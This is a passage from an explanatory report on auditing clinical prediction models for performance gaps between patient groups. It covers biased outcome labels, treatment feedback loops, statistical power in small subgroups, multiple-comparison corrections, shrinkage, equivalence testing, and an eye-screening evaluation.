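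Diseases that develop slowly leave more room for error in outcome labels. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, cite estimates that around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure are undiagnosed. In UK health records, they found that people with diabetes had about 10 times the odds of getting a urine test for kidney disease within six months as people without diabetes. Kidney disease in people without diabetes may therefore go unrecorded for longer.

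### When only flagged patients get the test

Selective verification occurs when patients get the confirming test mainly because the model flagged them. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and the model flags 60 of those 100 in each group. Clinicians test every flagged patient, but only half of the unflagged patients in group A and a tenth of those in group B.

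The tests find 20 of the 40 missed cases in group A but only 4 of the 40 in group B. Measured sensitivity is therefore 60 of 80, or 75%, in A and 60 of 64, or 94%, in B. True sensitivity is 60% in both groups, and the model looks better in B because fewer unflagged patients there had the test. PPV is still correct, because every flagged patient had the test.

Dividing the number of missed cases found (4) by the share of unflagged patients tested (0.1) gives the right answer here, 40, but only because the tested patients resemble the untested ones. Clinicians usually test the patients who look ill, so the correction usually overestimates the number of missed cases. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients avoids this but is inefficient. If the model flags 150 of the 1,000 patients, a sample of 100 from the other 850 would contain only about five cases, and the other 95 people would be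 tested unnecessarily.

A prediction can also influence the outcome label directly. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a readmission model. Hospitals may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model had rated high risk, which would make the prediction look accurate.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

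*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If clinicians respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays up, the alert counts as a false alarm even though it was useful.

If clinicians respond better to alerts in one group, the effect can reverse the apparent direction of a gap. Suppose 100 patients in each group would develop this complication without treatment, and the model flags 70 of them:

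| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Event prevented after the alert | 35 | 10 |
| Patients who have the event | 65 | 90 |
| Measured sensitivity | 35 of 65, or 54% | 60 of 90, or 67% |

The model seems to work better for group B, where far more patients came to harm. Before concluding that a model performs poorly for a group, an auditor should check how often clinicians treated the flagged patients in each group and how many patients had the event.

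Auditing only untreated patients avoids outcomes that the alerts changed, but it biases measures such as AUROC. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that clinicians treat the high-risk patients, so those who remain are mostly low-risk. In the extreme case where clinicians treat everyone the model flags, sensitivity among untreated patients is zero.

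Calibration and PPV remain valid under the restriction if, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The comparison can also account for other facts that influenced the clinician. Feng and colleagues show that even when this condition doesn't hold, an auditor can still detect a change over time as long as the bias stays constant. Comparing groups would require the bias to be the same in each group, which is doubtful if clinicians treat the groups differently.

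### Self-fulfilling predictions

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts by changing who gets treated. In a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer to ease their symptoms, then decides to reserve it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, but their tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws radiotherapy from the patients who benefit most from it.

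With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the AUROC for surviving six months rises as patients die:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Whether a rise in AUROC is good or bad news depends on who received treatment before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities:

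| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, it has not changed outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on it. So if an audit finds that calibration held steady in one group and slipped in another, the model may have helped only the second group.

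These results assume that the model adds one yes-or-no characteristic to a policy of treating everyone or no one. Treatment in most hospitals already varies between patients, so auditors can use the table to decide what to ask, but not to test for harm.

Retraining can make the harm worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they go without the support and die. After retraining on their records, the model predicts 0%. The records cannot show whether the treatment would have saved any of these patients, because none of them received it.

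### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Errors it can correct | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review of a random sample, including unflagged patients | Wrong or missing codes | Takes many hours and cannot reveal a disease that left no trace in the notes |
| Testing a random sample | Undertesting and selective verification | Requires consent, and most results will be negative |
| Silent running, with scores that clinicians cannot see | Outcomes changed by alerts | Patients go without alerts, and unequal testing continues |
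| Comparison with a period without alerts | Harm or benefit that accuracy measures miss | Other changes in care can affect the result |
| Random assignment of wards or clinicians to use the model | Harm or benefit that accuracy measures miss | Costs the most and can take years |

Chart review takes a lot of time. If two reviewers each read 500 records from each of two groups, at 10 minutes per record, they need about 333 hours in total. If 5% of patients have the outcome, they will find about 25 events per group. An auditor can find more events with the same effort by reviewing a larger share of high-scoring records, provided the results are weighted to match the whole population. Hiding the model's score from reviewers prevents it from influencing their answers.

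Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomly assign clinicians rather than compare outcomes over time, because other policy changes and general trends in outcomes can bias such comparisons. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that patients and practice may change so much during a trial that the model is out of date by the time the results arrive. A reasonable compromise is to run every new model silently first and to reserve trials for models that decide who receives a scarce or risky treatment.

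When a group's diagnoses come late, an auditor can try to estimate the missing ones. Cancer researchers already compare the stage of disease at diagnosis, since a group diagnosed at later stages has probably waited longer. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use this idea in a statistical model of the hidden disease stage, which estimates how many people would have been diagnosed if clinicians had tested them as often as they test a well-monitored reference group.

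In the simulation, an ordinary prediction model had an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1.34 in the underdiagnosed group, and the correction brought it to 1.02. For kidney disease in people without diabetes, the ratio went from 1.55 to 1.01. The kidney result is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the true number of cases and the "observed" count has to include the method's own estimates. The method also assumes that tests are perfectly accurate, that the disease never improves and that testing rates stay constant.

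### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled records

A hospital may have scores for tens of thousands of patients but only enough reviewers to label a few hundred. Semi-supervised estimation uses both sets of records. Gao and Gronsbell developed a version for subgroup audits called Infairness, which works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of records and have experts label them. Keep the model's score and flag for every record, labelled or not.
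2. Within each group, use the labelled records to fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the score, the flag and other useful facts, such as age or insurance. The regression allows curved relationships.
3. Apply the regression to the unlabelled records, so that each one receives a probability of having the outcome.
4. Calculate each group's sensitivity as the sum of these probabilities over flagged patients, divided by their sum over all patients.
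5. Subtract one group's sensitivity from the other's. Calculate the confidence interval from the regression's errors on labelled records that it did not use for fitting.

Suppose a group has 10,000 unlabelled records, of which the model flagged 1,000. If the probabilities average 40% among flagged patients and 2% among the rest, the group has an estimated 400 flagged cases and 180 missed cases. The estimated sensitivity is 400 of 580, or 69%.

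A small labelled sample may, by chance, contain too many or too few high-scoring patients. The estimate is more precise because the unlabelled records show how common these patients are. Including the score and the flag in the regression also makes its errors average out among flagged and unflagged patients. The estimate therefore approaches the true value as the labelled sample grows, even if the regression has the wrong shape.

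An earlier method, beta calibration, lacks this protection. In one simulation with 400 labels, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, the figure fell below 40% because the intervals narrowed around an incorrect estimate.

Gao and Gronsbell tried Infairness in two audits of real data:

| | Depression in discharge summaries | Enlarged heart on chest X-rays |
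|---|---|---|
| Groups | White and non-White patients | Women and men |
| Labelled patients | 872 | 500 |
| Unlabelled patients | 28,766 | 64,740 |
| Fall in variance, sensitivity gap | At least 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Fall in variance, false positive rate gap | At least 43.5% | 49% |

The 49% reduction in variance is calculated from the published efficiency ratio of 1.97, although the paper prints 56.3%. Halving the variance narrows a confidence interval by about 30%, which would otherwise require twice as many labels. The depression audit found no statistically significant gap. In the X-ray audit, Infairness indicated a possible difference in sensitivity between women and men.

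The method requires experts to label a random sample, either of all patients or within each group. If the hospital instead uses patients whom clinicians chose to test, the regression can spread the bias in those labels to every other record. Each group also needs enough labels. In a simulation with 100 labelled records, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the confidence intervals from this method and the others missed the true value too often.

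Infairness also assumes the expert labels are correct. In the example of unequal diagnosis, reviewers who relied on the clinicians' diagnoses would miss the same 40 cases in group B, and Infairness would report equal sensitivity with more confidence than before.

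## Small subgroups and statistical power

Even with accurate labels, a group may have too few cases for an auditor to tell a real performance gap from chance. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a gap of a given size if it exists. Case counts published from an audit at Stanford's hospital and clinics show how quickly cases become too few when patients are divided into groups.

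### The Stanford audit

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) examined two models that predict whether a patient will die within about a year. Clinicians use such predictions to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care a person would want near the end of life.

The first model, Epic's End-of-Life Index, uses 46 inputs and covers every adult in the health system. The second, which Stanford built, uses 13,189 inputs, mostly past orders for tests and procedures, and covers only patients in hospital. Neither uses race as an input. The researchers applied Epic's lower threshold (15% risk) in primary care and its higher one (45%) in hospital, while the Stanford model flags patients above 25%.

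Waiting for deaths would have delayed the audit by a year or more. The researchers instead asked clinicians the "surprise question", which is whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. They counted an answer of "no" as an event. These answers are a rough substitute for deaths. In a meta-analysis of 16 studies that Lu and colleagues cite, the question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died within a year, depending on the study.

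| Setting | Model | Labels | Events | Sensitivity | PPV | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Epic | 338 | 68 | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Inpatient oncology | Epic | 150 | 105 | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Inpatient oncology | Stanford | 114 | 79 | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| General wards | Epic | 305 | 133 | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| General wards | Stanford | 225 | 99 | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

When either model flagged a patient, clinicians usually agreed, but Epic's index missed most of the patients they were worried about. Clinicians could see the Stanford model's flag when they labelled patients, and one of the two oncologists sometimes consulted it, which biases the comparison in that model's favour. In primary care, the clinicians' labels covered two years and the index's predictions only one, so part of the O/E ratio of 4.1 comes from this mismatch.

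The work took an average of 115 person-hours per setting (145 in primary care, 88 in oncology and 111 on the general wards), spread over eight to ten months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 of those hours. In the two settings where the researchers had to recruit clinicians, they spent about 24 hours sending requests and another 24 organising gifts of chocolate. The clinicians took about seven hours to answer the questions. In primary care, 70 of 79 clinicians responded. But in the hospital settings, about a quarter of the labels for Epic's index and more than 40% of those for the Stanford model had no matching prediction or demographic record. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take 75 hours.

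They then presented the results to the people who would decide whether to use the models, and collected ten survey responses. All ten said that overall and subgroup performance would affect the decision, and nine said the same of calibration. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to making such audits routine, six named poor data quality in general, and five named lack of access to data. The decision makers were co-authors of the study, so the survey is weak evidence of how clinicians with no stake in an audit would receive one.

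### Testing the result for Hispanic patients

The most striking gap was among Hispanic oncology patients whose race was listed as "Other". Oncologists would not have been surprised if 22 of them died within a year. Epic's index flagged only 2 of those 22, compared with 28 of 105 such patients overall, and it flagged none of the 13 men among the 22.

Lu and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0 for the model's sensitivity in men. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed patients, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. If the model missed all 13 patients, it also misses everyone in every new sample, so the interval has no width. The same fault made groups with a single missed case look significantly worse than average. Lu and colleagues recognised the problem, dismissed results based on fewer than ten patients and recommended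 exact intervals for future audits.

An exact 95% interval contains every true sensitivity that could plausibly have produced the result. If the true sensitivity is s, the chance of missing all 13 men is (1 − s)¹³. That chance falls to 2.5% when s is 24.7%, so the interval runs from 0 to about 25%. For the whole group, where 2 of 22 cases were detected, the interval runs from 1% to 29%, which includes the overall sensitivity of 27%.

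Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would spread the flagged patients between two groups at least as unevenly as observed. The test should compare the subgroup with the other patients rather than with all patients, because the overall figure includes the subgroup.

| Group | Flagged in the group | Flagged among other patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, race "Other" | 2 of 22 (9%) | 26 of 83 (31%) | 0.055 |
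| Men in that group | 0 of 13 (0%) | 28 of 92 (30%) | 0.018 |

The men's result is significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.018), but the researchers examined dozens of groups. They split patients by sex, decade of age, race and ethnicity, and race and sex together, for each of the five rows in the table of results. Their published tables include only groups with a significant difference and still contain 60 rows. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, so three comparisons would raise 0.018 above 0.05. If an auditor tested 30 groups with no real gaps, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 43%. The true chance is somewhat smaller because the groups overlap and the smallest ones cannot produce such a low value.

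Lu and colleagues also argue that combining ethnicity with sex was crucial because it traced the problem to men, but the counts barely support this. The index flagged 2 of 9 Hispanic women and 0 of 13 Hispanic men. If it had flagged two of the 22 at random, both would have been women 16% of the time.

Calibration gives better evidence of a gap because it uses the scores of all 30 Hispanic patients, including those far below the threshold. The oncologists' answers counted as events for 73% of the Hispanic patients, close to the 70% for all patients, yet the average predicted risk was 11% for the Hispanic patients and 26% for the others. The O/E ratio was 6.9, compared with 3.0 overall. The gap could still reflect age, which the index uses and the comparison does not adjust for. On the general wards, the index underestimated risk slightly less for Hispanic patients than for patients overall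 (O/E ratios of 2.0 and 2.5). The oncology result is a good reason to collect more labels, but it is too weak to establish that the index works worse for Hispanic patients.

### How many events an audit needs

An auditor can work out beforehand how many events it takes to detect a gap in sensitivity:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) / k] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of events in the small group, p₁ and p₂ are the true sensitivities in the small group and the reference group, and k is how many times more events the reference group has. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. If the reference group is very large, the term with k is close to zero. Detecting a sensitivity of 70% in the small group against 80% in the reference group then requires 7.85 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1², or about 165 events in the small group.

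If a model predicts an outcome that affects 5% of admissions, and a patient group makes up 3% of admissions and has the outcome at the same rate, then about one admission in 667 involves a patient from that group who has the outcome. Observing 165 of these events would take about 110,000 admissions.

| Aim | Events in the group | Patients in the group | Admissions in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 60% sensitivity against 80% | 47 | 940 | 31,000 |
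| Detect 70% against 80% | 165 | 3,300 | 110,000 |
| Detect 75% against 80% | 590 | 11,800 | 390,000 |
| O/E ratio of 1, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.25 | 73 | 1,470 | 49,000 |
| AUROC of 0.80, with an interval 0.10 wide | 79 | 1,580 | 53,000 |

A hospital with 30,000 admissions a year would need almost four years of data to detect a ten-point gap and 13 years to detect a five-point gap. A single year would provide 45 events in the subgroup, enough to detect a gap of about 20 points.

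The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients with the outcome, so even a large group can give an imprecise estimate. The 3,300 patients in the second row include more than 3,100 without the outcome, which is enough to detect a gap of about two percentage points in specificity. In *KAISEN*, the synthetic test of audit methods, the median subgroup had 308 patients in the test data, and 54 of the 78 subgroups had fewer than 500. At a 5% outcome rate, about 15 patients in a group of 308 would have the outcome.

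When power is low, the significant gaps that an audit does find are also likely to be exaggerated. In the Stanford oncology data, suppose the index truly caught 31% of other patients and half that share of Hispanic patients. With 22 events among Hispanic patients and 83 among the others, an audit would detect this gap only about four times in ten. The measured gap would have to reach roughly 18 percentage points to be significant, although the true gap is under 16. A hospital should therefore expect significant gaps in small groups to shrink when it collects more data.

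### Setting a target for precision

The last two rows of the table come from a different kind of calculation. Instead of asking whether the study could detect a gap, the auditor decides how narrow the confidence interval should be. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend doing this for each measure of interest and taking the largest sample size that results. For the O/E ratio, the standard error on a logarithmic scale is:

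√[(1 − φ) / (N × φ)]

where N is the number of patients and φ the share who have the outcome. N × φ is the number of events, so events again drive the precision.

Riley and colleagues wrote these formulas for a whole validation study. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) point out that an auditor can apply such targets within minority groups. They also replace the single assumed value for the model's performance with a range of plausible values. An auditor can then choose a sample size that has, say, a 90% chance of achieving the desired precision, because a size that achieves it only on average will often fall short.

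A sample large enough for one performance measure may be too small for another. Lu and colleagues calculated their sample size using the formula for the observed/expected (O/E) ratio, aiming for a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.34. Because they expected 70% of oncology patients to have the outcome, they needed only 19 patients, or about 13 events. If the model flagged 4 of those 13, the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 9% to 61%. The calculation was also for the oncology sample as a whole and did not allow for subgroups.

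A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for a calibration plot. Riley and colleagues accept this only as a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predicted risks are spread. They simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model for COVID-19 patients, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated outcome rate ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. An auditor who drew a calibration plot for one small group could easily mistake chance variation for miscalibration.

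### Many groups, many chances of error

At the usual 5% level, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one false gap. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 is tested at the 0.25% level. This stricter level raises the number of events needed to detect 70% sensitivity against 80% from about 165 to about 314.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value below its limit and reports that gap and every gap ranked before it. On average, no more than 5% of the reported gaps will be false. This suits a first screening, where the next step is to gather more data. Bonferroni is the better choice when a single finding could lead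 the hospital to withdraw a model.

Naming a few main comparisons in advance reduces statistical power less than either correction does. A hospital might choose to compare sensitivity between the sexes and among the three largest ethnic groups, and label all other comparisons exploratory, including those for any group that a search algorithm finds.

Low statistical power remains a problem in large datasets because auditors divide them into narrower subgroups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) tested 158 subgroups of intensive care patients, using 50,650 admissions. The study measured how much two mortality models disagreed within each group, rather than performance gaps between groups, but it was limited by the same shortage of events. Power was adequate for 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic, 31% of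 those defined by two, and none of those defined by three, such as older men with heart disease.

Corrections for multiple comparisons also depend on each p-value being accurate, which it may not be in very small groups. In Adu Bonsu's simulations of groups of 25 patients with no true difference, the test indicated a difference 61% of the time. The standard formulas for such tests are approximations that suit large samples, so small groups need exact methods.

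### Summary scores that grow with noise

Chance alone widens the measured gap between the best and worst groups as an auditor compares more groups. Each group's measured performance includes random error, which spreads the groups' results apart. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this error also inflates other scores that summarize differences between many groups in one number.

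The effect is large for groups of the size hospitals work with. If a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in every group and each group has 50 events, the expected gap in measured sensitivity between the best and worst groups is about 13 percentage points with five groups, 17 with ten and 21 with twenty. A hospital that compared this model's performance by sex and by language would probably conclude that language was the greater problem, because there are more languages. The model would also exceed a limit of 0.10 on the gap in the rate of missed cases, like the one in the hospital readmission study, most of the time.

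For the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues give the size of the inflation exactly:

Expected variance of measured performance = true variance + average sampling variance

The auditor can subtract the variance due to sampling from the variance observed between groups. Suppose the sensitivities measured in ten groups have a standard deviation of 7 points, which is a variance of 49. With 50 events per group and a sensitivity of about 80%, sampling alone contributes a variance of 80 × 20 / 50 = 32. That leaves 17, so the true standard deviation between groups is about 4 points.

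A confidence interval for this figure needs a further correction, because bootstrapping adds a second round of sampling noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally sized groups with identical true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. Even after the first subtraction, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals included zero. After a second subtraction for the bootstrap's own noise, 99.7% of the intervals included zero. The researchers then tried the method on a model that predicts income from US census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in sensitivity by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

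A corrected variance shows only whether performance varies between groups. An auditor still has to look at each group's counts to learn which group the model serves badly.

### When "no significant difference" means equality

Lu and colleagues report no differences in performance by sex. If the 105 oncology cases were split evenly between men and women, and the index detected 27% of each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rates would extend about 17 percentage points in either direction, so their data could not have ruled out a serious disparity. A small audit will usually find no significant difference, so a vendor or hospital that treats this result as proof of fairness has an incentive to collect as little data as possible.

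An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof:

1. Before seeing any results, the hospital sets a margin, which is the largest gap it would tolerate.
2. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.
3. The auditor declares the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

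If the small group has 165 events, the reference group is very large, and measured sensitivity is exactly 80% in both, the 90% interval for the difference is ±5.1 percentage points. The groups would then pass an equivalence test with a ten-point margin but fail one with a five-point margin, even though the measured gap is zero.

The small group needs about 550 events, or 365,000 admissions at the rates used above, for an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin when the groups truly are equal. A ten-point margin requires about 137 events, or 91,000 admissions. If the hospital wants to rule out only worse performance in the small group, it can run just one of the two tests, and the five-point margin then requires about 400 events.

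A confidence interval for the gap between groups can show that the gap is real but too small to matter. If the interval runs from 1 to 3 points, the difference is statistically significant but well within a five-point margin. If it runs from −4 to 15, the data don't settle whether a meaningful gap exists, and the auditor should report the question as open.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

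When an auditor cannot get more events, statistical methods can make a small group's estimate more stable by using information from other patients, though each method requires an added assumption.

Hierarchical shrinkage pulls each group's result towards the average, and pulls hardest where the data are thinnest:

Shrunken estimate = w × group's result + (1 − w) × average, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

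Here σ is the standard error of the group's result and τ is the standard deviation of true performance across groups. For the 13 Hispanic men, the average is 26.7% and σ² is 26.7 × 73.3 / 13, or about 150. If τ is 10 points, τ² is 100 and w is 0.40. The estimate moves from 0% to 16% (0.6 × 26.7). For a group with 200 events, w would be 0.91 and the estimate would hardly move.

The shrunken estimate depends on τ, which an auditor has to estimate from the groups themselves. The men's estimate would be 23% with τ at 5 points and 7% with τ at 20. Shrinkage reduces the average error across all groups, but it makes a small group for which the model truly performs badly look closer to normal. Adu Bonsu suggests it as an interim measure while a hospital gathers more data. An auditor who uses it should report the raw count, 0 of 13, beside the shrunken figure.

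When groups are defined by several attributes at once, the estimate for one group can use data from others that share some of its attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) replaces separate estimates for each combination of attributes with one regression across all of them. Four racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 32 combinations, but a regression that adds up the effects of race, sex and age has only eight coefficients, each estimated from far more patients than any one combination contains. On two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, the regression approach was considerably more accurate than separate estimates, especially for small groups.

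The simple regression can mislead because it assumes that the effects of each attribute add up. If sensitivity is 80% for White men, 5 points lower for women and 10 points lower for Black patients, it predicts 65% for Black women. If their true sensitivity is 50%, the regression will miss the kind of harm that leads auditors to combine attributes. The paper uses goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the added effects are enough, and an auditor can include further terms if they are not. But these tests also need events, so they are least able to detect a problem in the smallest combined groups.

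### Matching the test to the group

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses the test according to the size of the group. The method was developed to compare how often a model makes favourable decisions, and the paper extends the mathematics to other measures. For sensitivity, the auditor would count flagged and missed cases in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, the method uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise, it assumes at first that every rate is equally likely, updates this with the data and reports the range that holds 95% of the updated probability.

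The second version gives a probability of about 0.8% that the AI's true sensitivity is at least as high for the 13 Hispanic men as for other patients. This agrees closely with Fisher's test. The method tests one group at a time, so the auditor must still correct for the number of groups.

The most useful result is a limit on the differences an audit can detect. If a model misses 30% of cases overall, a group with ten cases needs at least six misses before the test detects a disadvantage. If the model misses half of all cases, the same group needs at least nine. If it misses 90%, no group with fewer than 35 cases can produce a significant result, even when the model misses all of them. A hospital can look up these limits before the audit and disclose which groups it cannot assess.

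### Pooling hospitals

The surest remedy is to collect more events, which for a rare group usually means combining data from several hospitals. Ten hospitals with 30,000 admissions each would supply 450 events a year in the group from the earlier example, instead of 45. Merging the records can create a false gap, as it can with hospital units, so the auditor should calculate the gap within each hospital and then average the results.

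With 45 events, the standard error of one hospital's gap is about 6 points. Averaging the gaps across ten such hospitals reduces the standard error to 1.9 points if the true gap is the same everywhere. If the true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error falls only to 2.5 points, and the average no longer describes any particular hospital. A hospital could have a serious problem even when the pooled gap is close to zero.

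Such variation is plausible, because the sepsis model's AUROC and suitable threshold differed widely between US health systems. Adu Bonsu's index of disagreement between models ranged from 0.03 to 0.39 across 145 hospitals. Some of that spread must be noise, because the minimum for including a hospital was only 50 test patients.

Pooling several years of data from one hospital avoids differences between sites, but the model, the patients or the coding may have changed over that time. Lu and colleagues recommend that reviewers label more patients from groups that would otherwise be too small. The Infairness method gets more information from a few labels by combining them with many unlabelled records.

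### An evaluation with enough cases

The English diabetic eye screening programme provides an example of an audit designed to compare subgroups from the start. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, published in November 2025, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested commercial systems that look for diabetic damage to the retina. They invited 25 vendors, of whom eight took part, and ran every system on the same 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The population was well suited to comparing ethnic groups, as 32% of the visits analysed were by White patients, 39% by South Asian patients and 17% by Black patients.

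The researchers based the sample size on proliferative retinopathy, the rarest and most serious grade. They wanted enough cases that, if the systems detected the disease equally well in the three main ethnic groups, the lower confidence limits for sensitivity would differ by no more than one percentage point between groups. This required about 200,000 visits, of which 1,978 had that grade. Human graders supplied the outcome labels, which the vendors never saw.

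For the more severe grades, the systems' sensitivity was between 96% and nearly 100%, and typically varied by less than two points between groups of patients. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that performance was equitable. Their own figures are less even for all disease that needs referral, which includes milder retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina:

| System | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | Sensitivity, South Asian | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black |
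|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| Eyecheckup | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 70.5% | 69.3% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.5% | 23.6% |

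Three systems were at least five points less sensitive for Black patients than for White patients. DRISTi and Retmarker also had higher false positive rates among White patients, so part of their gap reflects a general tendency to flag White patients more often. OphtAI's false positive rates were nearly equal, so that tendency is less likely to explain its gap. The published intervals put OphtAI's true difference between about 4 and 6 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, although the figures do not account for age and treat repeat visits by the same person as independent.

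The programme requires its human graders to catch more than 85% of disease that needs referral. DRISTi catches 87.2% overall, but its interval for Black patients, 82.8% to 84.9%, is entirely below that standard.

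## Why performance differs between groups

In the English eye-screening figures, OphtAI was less sensitive for Black patients than for White patients, but the figures are not enough to identify the cause. The vendor may have trained the system on too few images from Black patients, or the Black patients with disease may have had milder damage that is harder to see. More training images would help in the first case but might not help at all in the second.

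### Candidate causes and their remedies

| Cause | Example | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training data | The developer had few X-rays of young women | Retrain with more of them and see whether performance improves | Collect more data |
| Different case mix | One group is older or has milder disease | Compare patients of similar age and severity | Extra checks for the kinds of patient the model handles badly |
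| Different presentation | The same disease looks different in men and women | See whether the gap persists among equally ill patients | Better inputs, or a second test |
| Measurement error | Pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen in darker skin | Compare with a more accurate device, or review charts | Replace the device or correct the labels |
| Selection into the dataset | Patients from one group more often go elsewhere for follow-up | Compare the dataset with everyone the hospital serves | Trace the missing patients |
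| Threshold choice | The model ranks patients equally well in both groups but scores one group lower | See whether sensitivity and false positive rate are both lower in that group | Recalibrate the scores or move the threshold |

Performance gaps between groups can have several causes at once. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) investigates whether breast tissue contributes to the gaps between men and women in chest X-ray models by leaving the lungs underexposed. Earlier researchers had balanced the sexes in the training data, but some of the gaps remained, so a hospital that paid for more images of women might not eliminate them.

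### Four kinds of shift

Stephen Pfohl and colleagues, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, sort differences between groups by where they enter the chain of causes. Sometimes the facts a model receives help to cause the outcome, as smoking helps to cause a heart attack. Sometimes the disease causes the facts, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. Either way, there are two places where groups can differ:

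| Shift | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The recorded facts | The risk that goes with them | One group is older, but people of the same age and blood pressure have the same risk of stroke |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with the same facts | The recorded facts | One group breathes more polluted air, which nobody records |
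| Label shift | How common the disease is | How it looks | Tuberculosis is more common in one group but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Presentation shift | How the disease looks | How common it is | Doctors diagnose one group later, so the same disease looks more advanced |

The last example comes from *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024). Real groups often differ in more than one of these ways. Pfohl and colleagues include in their diagrams an unrecorded factor, such as living conditions, that tends to differ between groups, rather than treating race itself as a cause of illness.

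They then consider the best possible model, which predicts each patient's true risk given the information it receives. Even this model does not guarantee equal average performance across groups in any of the four settings. Measures such as sensitivity depend on how risk is spread within a group, as with the two calibrated groups in the section on measures, and more data or a better algorithm would not change that spread.

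The kind of shift determines which comparison removes the gap:

- **Covariate shift.** The gap disappears between patients with the same recorded facts.
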